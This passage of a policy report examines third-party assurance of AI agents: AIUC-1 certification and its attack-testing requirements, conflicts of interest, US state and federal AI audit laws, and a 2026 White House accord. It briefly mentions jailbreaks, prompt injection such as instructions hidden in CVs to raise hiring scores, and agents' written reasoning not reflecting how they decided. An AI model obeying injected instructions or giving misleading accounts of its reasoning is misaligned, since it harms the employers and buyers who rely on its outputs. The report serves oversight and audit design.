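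In a SOC 2 examination, the accountant could check that the logs were complete and that someone had followed up the 60 flagged responses, then use the sample report as evidence that the vendor tests its agent before release. The accountant's signed opinion would cover the vendor's controls, not the 3 per cent failure rate. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would similarly treat the report as a record that the vendor had followed its testing procedure.

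## AIUC-1: a certificate for AI agents based on repeated attack tests

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires the attack testing that SOC 2 leaves optional. Vendors must let outsiders attack their agents before certification and at least every three months afterwards.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes the AIUC-1 standard and also sells insurance against damage caused by AI agents. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic.

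### From scoping to certificate

The vendor first chooses which agent to submit. Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. A company that makes software for shops would therefore submit its refund agent before an assistant that drafts product descriptions.

AIUC described its division of labour in July 2026 in AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. Together with the auditors' accounts, it gives this picture:

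| Task | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the agent and what the assessment covers | The vendor | At the start |
| Help the vendor find and fix gaps | AIUC | Before the audit |
| Examine policies, safeguards and records | An auditor accredited by AIUC | Yearly |
| Attack the agent | AIUC | Before certification, then at least every three months |
| Review the results and issue the certificate | AIUC | Yearly |

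The process usually takes four to eight weeks. According to Sensiba, which audits against the standard, the auditor reads the agent's production code, configuration and logs. This examines the product more directly than a review of written policies does, since a policy may state a refund limit that the code doesn't enforce.

The certificate is valid for 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, whose customer-service agent is certified. A buyer who sees the certificate in its eleventh month should ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the agent may have changed several times since the audit.

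AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so two agents certified in the same year may have met different versions. The 15 July 2026 release has 51 requirements in force, which cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Some are optional, including one on flagging high-risk output for human review.

### What the testing requirements ask for

Six of the 51 requirements deal with outside testing. They cover attacks, harmful output, misuse of tools, invented facts, answers outside the agent's purpose, and other serious risks on a list drawn up for that agent.

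**Attack resistance (B001).** The vendor runs adversarial tests at least quarterly. The standard's examples include red teaming, jailbreaks, prompt injection and simulated malicious use of the agent's tools. The vendor records the test cases, methods and results, and assigns each weakness an owner and a deadline for fixing it, according to its severity.

B001 is titled "Third-party testing of adversarial robustness", but unlike the other five requirements, its text doesn't require the vendor to appoint an outsider, so on its own it could allow in-house testing. However, AIUC's submission lists B001 among the external evaluations, and AIUC runs the technical tests for certification, so a certified agent should have been attacked by outside testers. A company that only claims to "follow AIUC-1" may have tested its agent in-house.

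**Harmful output (C010).** The vendor has outside experts test at least every three months for output such as abuse, bias, deception and high-risk advice. It records the experts' qualifications and independence, the scope and results of the tests, and any fixes. The standard mentions ToxiGen, a published collection of toxic and harmless statements, as a possible benchmark. Such collections make products easier to compare, but Nasr and colleagues' experiments showed how much a fixed set of attacks can miss.

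**Tool use (D004).** Outside testers try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its intended scope. The required records are the same as for harmful output.

D004 matters most for a refund agent, because a wrong payment usually costs more than a rude reply. AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as an example in its submission. The vendor first shows that the agent can use only approved tools and that the system limits its transactions and records each action. A tester then tries to get past those limits.

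A related requirement, D003, treats transaction limits as a core control but human approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental one. A certified agent with a $200 limit could therefore pay out $199 repeatedly without anyone's approval. A buyer who wants human approval of refunds or a daily cap on their total would need to ask for it separately.

### How many tests, and who decides what counts as a failure

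None of the six requirements sets a minimum number of attacks. Sensiba says an agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate. KPMG (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, reported more than 900 technical tests when it announced a certificate for one of its AI platforms in August. Both figures may be right, since one test can include several prompts.

Even 900 tests can provide little evidence about each risk when they are divided among several. If an agent passed 900 independent tests of the same kind, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.33 per cent. If the tests were split equally among the six requirements, each would have 150, and the upper limit for each would rise to about 2 per cent. A buyer of a refund agent should therefore ask how many tests involved tools, and how many of those involved payments.

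The six requirements also don't set a maximum failure rate. They don't specify whether a person or a model decides that a response is a failure, or how accurate that judge must be. AIUC conducts the tests and issues the certificate, so certification depends largely on its own criteria. Two agents with different failure rates could hold the same certificate, and a buyer would have to see the test results to tell them apart.

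The standard is clearer about who is responsible within the vendor. Under requirement E004, the vendor decides which changes need approval and makes one person accountable for approving each kind. Examples of such changes include a new model, a removed safeguard and a 10 per cent change in the agent's test performance. Under C002, the vendor tests the agent internally before deployment and gets the accountable person's sign-off.

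That person approves the vendor's decision to release a version. The auditor is responsible for the audit report and AIUC for the certificate, but under the testing requirements no named individual has to sign the attack results. An accountant who issues a SOC 2 opinion risks a licence that a state board can revoke. AIUC risks its reputation, and possibly some money if it also insures the agent.

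### The conflict-of-interest objection

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, is the fullest independent assessment of the scheme. Zeltser thinks the most important question is the chain of incentives. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Another critic, Zack Korman, has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step.

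Zeltser compares AIUC with credit-rating agencies, which companies pay to rate their debt. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC would likewise lose business if it rejected too many vendors, and a rejected vendor would be less likely to buy its insurance.

AIUC is a third party in ISO/IEC's terms. The objection is about its impartiality, and is strongest where AIUC helps a vendor fix gaps and then tests the result. If AIUC's staff recommend a filter for hostile messages and the filter fails the test, the failure also reflects on their advice. The rules for ISO certifiers and FedRAMP assessors both guard against mixing advice with assessment in this way.

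AIUC itself accredits the firms that audit against AIUC-1, so accreditation doesn't provide the usual outside check either. By contrast, BSI, a certification body that carries out AIUC-1 audits, holds accreditation from three separate bodies for its ISO/IEC 42001 work. AIUC does distinguish between provisional and full accreditation, and Sensiba became fully accredited in November after a provisional period (Sensiba, 2026). But an audit firm that needs AIUC's approval to do this work has a reason not to criticise AIUC's tests.

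### Whether insurance rewards accuracy

AIUC's founders argue that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This would distinguish AIUC from the credit-rating agencies, which didn't have to repay investors when highly rated debt turned out to be worthless.

The strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose AIUC would earn $50,000 from certifying a weak agent, and the agent's weaknesses would add $200,000 to expected insurance claims. If AIUC paid every claim in full, it would expect to lose $150,000 by certifying the agent. If it paid only a tenth of the losses, it would expect to gain $30,000, before counting any damage to its reputation.

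*AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from the AI security company Mindgard, describes AIUC's exposure as commission, part of it contingent, on a partner insurer's policies. If that is right, AIUC's position is closer to the second case, and the partner insurer has more reason than AIUC to want strict tests.

Even if AIUC bears a large share of insured losses, its financial reason to look for harms is limited. It wouldn't pay claims for a certified vendor that doesn't buy its insurance. A policy also covers only certain losses up to a maximum, so AIUC would have less financial reason to look for harms outside that coverage.

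An insurer can also profit from covering a risky agent if it charges enough, just as car insurers cover inexperienced drivers. Insurance therefore gives AIUC a financial reason to estimate risk accurately, which is useful, but buyers may assume the certificate means the risk is low. They might learn more from the premium than from the certificate, because the premium varies with the risk.

### How far the safeguards go

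Several safeguards reduce the conflict. Outside auditors examine the vendor's controls, so AIUC doesn't produce all the evidence. AIUC publishes the standard and a history of its changes, which makes it harder to weaken a requirement unnoticed. Contributors to the standard include MITRE, a US research non-profit, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. AIUC also disclosed its commercial interest to the FSB.

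These measures protect the wording of the standard more than the result of a particular test. An auditor may find excellent logs and access rules and still be unable to tell whether AIUC's attacks were too easy. Another laboratory could provide a stronger safeguard by repeating a sample of AIUC's tests with its own attacks. AIUC could also publish the number of serious incidents and insurance claims involving certified agents, which would show over time whether certification predicts fewer losses.

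Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, announced in May that its agents had earned the certificate and that its platform supports AIUC-1 audits. An audit firm could therefore use software that AIUC tested to gather evidence about another company's agent. Any flaw that AIUC's tests missed in that software could then affect later audits.

AIUC warned of this kind of risk in its submission to the FSB, saying that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC itself as long as it performs the technical tests for every certificate.

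### AIUC's advice to financial regulators

In June 2026, the FSB asked for comments on how financial institutions should adopt AI. AIUC replied on 22 July and proposed that, for important or high-risk uses, "functionally independent" people should review both the tests and the evidence that safeguards work. These reviewers would need relevant skills and be separate from the system's development and daily operation.

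AIUC would not let a system's builders or operators assess it, and neither do NIST's SP 800-53 controls. The assessors could still work for the institution, for example in an internal control department. AIUC would have institutions consider outside assessors when they lack expertise, independence or access to evidence, or when the system has substantial autonomy. This is less demanding than AIUC's own certificate, which always involves outsiders.

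The review would end in a written conclusion about one use of the system. The conclusion would state what the reviewers assessed, the tests and findings, the remaining risks, the accountable decision-maker and the changes that would require another assessment. The bank would decide whether the risk was acceptable. AIUC doesn't ask for the decision-maker's signature, but a record of who decided would make it harder for the bank to blame the vendor or the assessor later.

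AIUC also told the FSB that a vendor's certificate doesn't show that a system is properly set up at the bank that buys it. Suppose AIUC tests a refund agent with a $200 limit, and a bank then connects the agent to the bank's own payment system with a $5,000 limit. The certificate would still be useful evidence about the vendor, but the bank would need to test the agent in its new setup. Under AIUC's proposal, somebody outside the team running the agent would review those tests, and the bank would record who approved the agent's use.

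AIUC prefers records of an agent's inputs, actions, permissions and human approvals to the agent's written reasoning as evidence of what it did, because that reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached a decision. For a disputed refund, this means starting with the payment record and treating the agent's explanation as unverified.

The submission also asked the FSB to publish an example of an institution restricting, delaying or rejecting an AI system because the evidence or controls were insufficient. These were proposals to regulators, so they don't change what a vendor must do to earn AIUC-1.

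### The joint offering with the AICPA

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a certification they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, as Bramwell reported. The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's guide for accounting firms, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The Journal of Accountancy says it is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

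The pairing makes sense because SOC 2 covers the vendor's controls, while the AIUC-1 tests show how the agent responds when someone attacks it.

If the joint offering keeps each scheme's current roles, a licensed accountant will sign an opinion on the vendor's controls, while AIUC will attack the agent and issue the certificate. If the accountant also relied on AIUC's test results, they would have to judge whether those results were relevant and reliable, which would include examining how AIUC chose the attacks and how often any model judge was wrong. That would give the attack tests an outside check that they otherwise lack.

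If the accountant's opinion covered only the controls, a buyer would receive two documents, each backed by different people. The buyer might wrongly assume the accountant had vouched for both, and the vendor might encourage this mistake by advertising the agent as "AICPA-assured".

The AICPA's warnings about compliance-tool providers are also relevant to AIUC. An accounting firm that depended on AIUC for accreditation and client referrals could find it awkward to report that AIUC's evidence was weak. The firm would need to treat this relationship as a possible threat to its objectivity, even if it had no ties to the vendor.

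### What the certificate is worth to buyers and insurers

It isn't yet clear how much buyers care about the certificate. Konrad (2025) reported in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* that start-up founders had mixed reactions when AIUC launched. Zeltser writes that a vendor's clearest reason to seek the certificate would be that its buyers ask for one. Much of the enthusiasm since the launch has come from companies that hold the certificate or sell audits, and both benefit if demand grows.

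Vendors can now add the certificate to their entries in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry, where buyers can look up companies' security assessments. Listing makes the certificate easier to find, but it isn't evidence that buyers require it. The Alliance also helped develop the standard, so the listing isn't an independent endorsement.

Zeltser advises buyers to treat the certificate as useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to AI agents, and to start by checking its scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit. The buyer should find out which agent, model versions, tools and data the assessment covered. A report that omits those details probably won't cover the version the buyer will use.

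Zeltser also recommends looking closely at the tests behind the safety and society requirements, because a vendor may be able to rely on documents alone in these areas. The wording of the society requirements supports this concern, since the vendor must "implement or document" safeguards against catastrophic misuse. The concern applies less to safety, where C010 requires outside tests of harmful output.

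A buyer could also use AIUC's advice to the FSB when negotiating a contract. AIUC lists changes that should lead an institution to reassess a system, including a new model, new instructions, extra tools and higher transaction limits. A shop could require the vendor to report any such change before it takes effect and to provide new test results for anything the change might affect. Otherwise, the shop may learn about a new model only when the agent starts behaving differently.

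Repeated tests give insurers information about a product with little claims history. The tests measure how often an attack works, but an insurer also needs to know how often attackers will try and how much each success will cost. A 3 per cent success rate could be acceptable if the agent can refund $20 but ruinous if it can refund $20,000. This is probably why AIUC suggested that the FSB have institutions record the largest transactions an agent can make and how quickly it can make them.

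The certificate provides no compensation when an agent fails. Liability insurance generally protects the policyholder against claims from others, so a vendor's policy may not compensate a shop unless the vendor is legally responsible for the shop's loss. A shop that chooses a vendor partly because of its insurance should check whose losses the policy covers, its limits and exclusions, and whether it still applies if the model changes.

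The vendor could use the sample report as evidence of internal testing before release if the accountable person reviewed it and signed the approval. It wouldn't count as one of the quarterly outside tests, because the vendor's own staff ran it. AIUC would run its own attacks on the refund agent. The standard's text doesn't establish whether a 3 per cent failure rate would prevent certification.

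## City and state laws that require or license outside AI auditors

AIUC-1 certification is voluntary for vendors, but New York City and Illinois require some outside audits, and California has begun to regulate who may sell them. New York City's law is the oldest and the only one with a compliance record.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

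Under the city's rules, an independent auditor is a person or group capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything the audit covers. Three things disqualify an auditor:

- having helped to use, develop or distribute the tool;
- having an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor at any point during the audit;
- having a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company during the audit.

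This rule is clearer than NIST's MEASURE 1.3 because no one who works for the employer or the vendor can qualify as the auditor. The employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

The audit consists mostly of calculating impact ratios. For a tool that selects candidates, a group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 80 of 200 men (40 per cent) and 45 of 150 women (30 per cent), the men's ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and ethnicity. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

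American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. The employer in this example could publish its ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The audit also isn't adversarial, so it wouldn't reveal, for example, that applicants could raise their scores by hiding instructions to the software in their CVs.

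### How many employers complied

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters see a score but also read the CVs can decide that its tool isn't covered without telling anyone. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has one the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

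Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may really have been that even-handed, but employers with worse results also had a reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't apply.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

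Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well, because candidates usually learn about a tool from the employer's notice, and a non-compliant employer hasn't posted one. The Comptroller's 17 cases are only "potential" ones, since even a state auditor may need an employer's internal records to know how much the employer relied on a score.

A good definition of independence therefore achieves little if employers decide for themselves whether they need an auditor. One remedy would be to require each employer to file a short statement listing its hiring software and explaining why any unaudited tool is exempt. The city could then check a sample of those explanations and punish employers for false ones.

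### Illinois: a yearly audit of frontier developers

Illinois's SB 315 makes it harder for companies to decide that they aren't covered. Its audit rule applies to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company's revenue is much harder to argue about than how much weight its recruiters give a score. The state will also publish a list of registered developers.

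Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed a bill in early July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Similar laws in California and New York require large developers to publish their safety plans but do not require audits.

Illinois's SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An early version had few rules on who could be an auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes Senator John Curran's complaint that nothing would stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Legislators then added qualifications for auditors, and Curran became a co-sponsor.

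Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each qualifying developer to hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

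These conditions exclude auditors who are shareholders or charge success fees, but they don't explicitly exclude an auditor that earns most of its income from one developer, sells that developer consulting services or hopes to work for it later. EU notified bodies are specifically banned from consulting work that creates a conflict of interest.

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. However, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are understandable for a document describing how to steal a model, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to show later what the audit covered.

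### What the Illinois auditor checks

The audit covers compliance with section 10, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The audit does not have to cover the Act's separate rules on incident reports and whistleblowers.

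The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess these risks and its safeguards. The Act doesn't specify what those third parties must do, so the auditor can check only whether the developer did what it promised, whether that was to have an outside laboratory spend a month trying to break each model's safeguards or just to consult outside experts. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the matching provisions in California and New York as a "self-described policy commitment", which seems to fit this one too.

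The Illinois audit is closer to a SOC 2 examination than to red teaming. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The auditor doesn't have to attack the model or decide whether it is safe enough to release.

The report must list the people involved, any conflicts of interest, the methods and the kinds of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

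The developer decides what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The Act exempts unredacted reports that the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them. Officials might get them through a lawsuit.

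### Who pays for a false statement in Illinois

The first time a large developer breaks the Act, the penalty can reach $1 million, and each later violation can cost it as much as $3 million. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to follow its own framework, and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, whereas the EU AI Act's maximum fine for similar companies is at least 3 per cent.

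The penalty section lists no offence for auditors. An auditor who signed a false report might still face a claim for fraud or breach of contract under other laws, but would have no AI auditor's licence that could be revoked. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so a member of the public who relied on the report would also have to bring any claim under other laws.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that audit reports could become roadmaps for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in the audit process. Developers can be fined for breaking promises in their frameworks, which could push them to promise less, or less specifically. The auditor's published recommendations may create some pressure in the other direction.

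### California: rules for auditors

California approved two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire any. SB 813 deals with expertise, and AB 1405 creates a register.

SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants will submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use.

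When writing the criteria, the agency must consider whether an organisation has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses and is free from that company's control when it reaches its conclusions. Verifiers may charge reasonable market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. They must also manage financial relationships so that these don't affect their judgement. That requirement could cover an auditor with only one large client, which Illinois's wording doesn't seem to cover.

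SB 813 requires a designated verifier to report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding or governance. It doesn't require anyone to publish the audits themselves, and it gives verifiers no right of access to a company's systems. Companies hire verifiers voluntarily, so access will depend on the contract.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that consider misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor record-keeping. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive, so a good audit gives the developer some legal benefit but not immunity.

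Supporters had wanted the law to do more. In a July letter, Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investment organisation, described a two-tier system in which the state would set desired outcomes for safety, privacy, security and accuracy, and accredited experts would verify them. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of the bill that would have created a state commission and two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and a more advanced one for safety. The final law includes neither. It regulates who may be called a verifier but doesn't set a safety standard that models must meet.

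### California's auditor registry

AB 1405 is stricter about who may audit AI systems. The agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements, and anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website.

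Registered auditors can't take on a client if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. An auditor who breaks the rules can be removed from the registry and referred to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these duties, since the state's accountancy board already supervises them.

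Legislators weakened one safeguard before passing the law. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply to the client days later. The general conflict rule might still cover an auditor who planned this during the audit, but the planning would be difficult to prove.

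SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems an AI product needs to comply with state law. A firm that attacks a chatbot to test it for a buyer probably isn't conducting a covered audit and wouldn't have to register. An audit of compliance with Illinois law may also fall outside the definition, if "state law" means California's.

California is setting up a system to supervise AI auditors, though its laws create little demand for audits. Illinois requires audits, starting a year before California's registry has to open, but does not supervise the auditors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

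### Virginia's study

Virginia has not yet decided whether to license auditors. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to investigate licensing and recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators in Illinois and California, expects Virginia to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. A related law, SB 384, calls for a study of whether a licensing system is feasible and what effect it would have.

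Neither law requires companies to hire an auditor, and Virginia would need a later bill to set rules on independence, payment, access and publication.

### The draft Great American AI Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a proposal in Congress, would make audits compulsory and license the auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft dated 2 June, and DLA Piper still described it as a draft in late July. It has no legal force, and its wording could change considerably before any vote.

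Under section 112, large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year of enactment and have an audit every six months. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would issue the licences. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry as a whole, not just of the company they audit. This would be hard for a firm whose fees would come from AI companies. The draft leaves the details to later regulations.

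These verifiers would also do more than Illinois's auditors: they would check the developer's compliance and then judge whether its safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Section 112 doesn't mention red teaming, but it would be hard to judge a safeguard properly without seeing someone try to defeat it.

The verifier would send its report to the center, and the lead auditor would certify that it was accurate, complete in all material respects and free from conflicts of interest. The center could demand an unredacted copy, but the public couldn't obtain the report through a freedom-of-information request. The federal government would therefore see more than Illinois officials are guaranteed to see, although the public would see less. If new information undermined an earlier conclusion, the verifier would have seven days to tell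 the center.

Developers could be fined $1 million for each day of a violation. The draft forbids verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting material facts, but its fines apply only to developers, so a verifier's main risk would be losing its licence. The center would have to revoke the licence if models the firm had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk, or if the firm's methods became obsolete.

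The draft would also protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits if a catastrophe occurred. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might accept work where one mistake could bankrupt them. But the draft would also protect careless verifiers, and liability for false assurance is one of the usual remedies for auditors who are too lenient.

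The audit rules would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. That would allow about four rounds of audits. During the same period, states couldn't enforce laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. This would probably displace much of Illinois's Act, since the draft counts safety decisions made before release as part of development.

Illinois lets a developer comply with its Act by following a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if that law or document requires comparable independent audits. The voluntary White House accord of 2026 would probably not qualify.

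| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Draft federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an auditor? | Yes, yearly | No | No | Yes, every six months |
| Main test of independence | No financial interest in either direction | No operational or management dependence | No relationship likely to impair objectivity | Independence from the AI industry |
| Who receives the audit report | The developer; the state and public get a redacted copy | No rule | The client | The federal center |
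| What an auditor risks for a false report | Nothing under the Act itself | Losing its designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | Losing its licence |
| When it applies | From January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 | From January 2029 | Within a year of enactment, if Congress passes it |

### The UK's attempt to build a market first

The UK took a less coercive approach in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). "Assurance" here means measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The department counted more than 524 companies in the British market, which together were worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It thought that figure could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI were removed, which would require growth of about 30 per cent a year.

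Independent firms make up only a small part of that market. The government planned to help them grow through a consortium that would draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, with professional certification as a possible later step. It also promised an £11 million innovation fund. Anyone could continue selling AI audits in the meantime. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, so its successor may choose differently.

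The British plan avoids setting rules before anyone knows what a good audit looks like, but it does little about bad auditors today. A firm that ignores a voluntary code may lose some customers, but it could lose the right to sell covered audits if it breaks California's rules.

### Whether to license auditors before the methods are ready

One argument for licensing auditors is that a buyer who reads that a model's safeguards held can't easily tell whether the auditor tried hard to break them. Licensed auditors could lose their licences for poor work, and the authorities have a reason to inspect their records before a disaster. Firms may also train auditors if they are assured of demand. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify in Illinois at first, because financial auditors often lack knowledge of AI safety, while safety researchers often lack audit experience or the necessary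 independence.

The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors with financial auditors, and argues that the collapse of Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal shows how much an auditor risks. The example also shows the limits of licensing, because Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though its accountants had licences, established standards and a valuable reputation.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge, because it is hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure and people disagree about the main risks. State licensing of auditors based on today's tests could discourage the development of better ones and give the public too much confidence in the results. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to the Illinois bill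 on similar grounds, saying it would have private firms make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

If only three licensed firms were qualified to audit frontier developers, a regulator might hesitate to suspend one. High licensing costs could also exclude the university groups and small laboratories that invent new attacks.

These objections are much stronger against licensing an auditor's methods than against regulating its conduct. A state doesn't need a settled science of AI testing to ban success fees, require auditors to keep their records, or punish them for reporting tests they didn't run. California could start with rules like these and, as SB 813 requires, regularly revise its criteria for expertise as methods improve.

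The federal draft would require much more of the methods. Before issuing a licence, the center would have to find that an applicant's plan was adequate "to ensure" acceptable risk in every category of catastrophe. On present evidence, it might have to reject nearly every applicant or accept plans that can't ensure that. A more realistic licence would require verifiers to state what they tested and how uncertain their conclusions were.

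None of these laws would require the refund agent's vendor to hire an outside auditor, because the agent doesn't select job candidates and the vendor hasn't trained a frontier model. The sample report wouldn't count as an independent audit under any of them, because the vendor's own staff ran the test. An auditor hired to check the vendor's compliance with California law could use the sample report as evidence, but from 2029 that auditor would have to register and sign a separate report.

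## The 2026 White House accord and outside evaluators at frontier developers

Six large AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois starts to require it. They first agreed to outside audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and company leaders signed on 29 September.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later commitments. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

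1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
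4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

As Mascellino describes them, none of the layers calls for adversarial testing. An auditor could assess a control by trying to get past it, but could instead read the company's records of how often it had worked. The leaders who signed the accord promised what their companies would do, but they didn't attest that the controls work, and the accord has no provision for a named person to do so later.

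The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The text says these measures may eventually belong in law.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December the six companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs.

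| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and schedule for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

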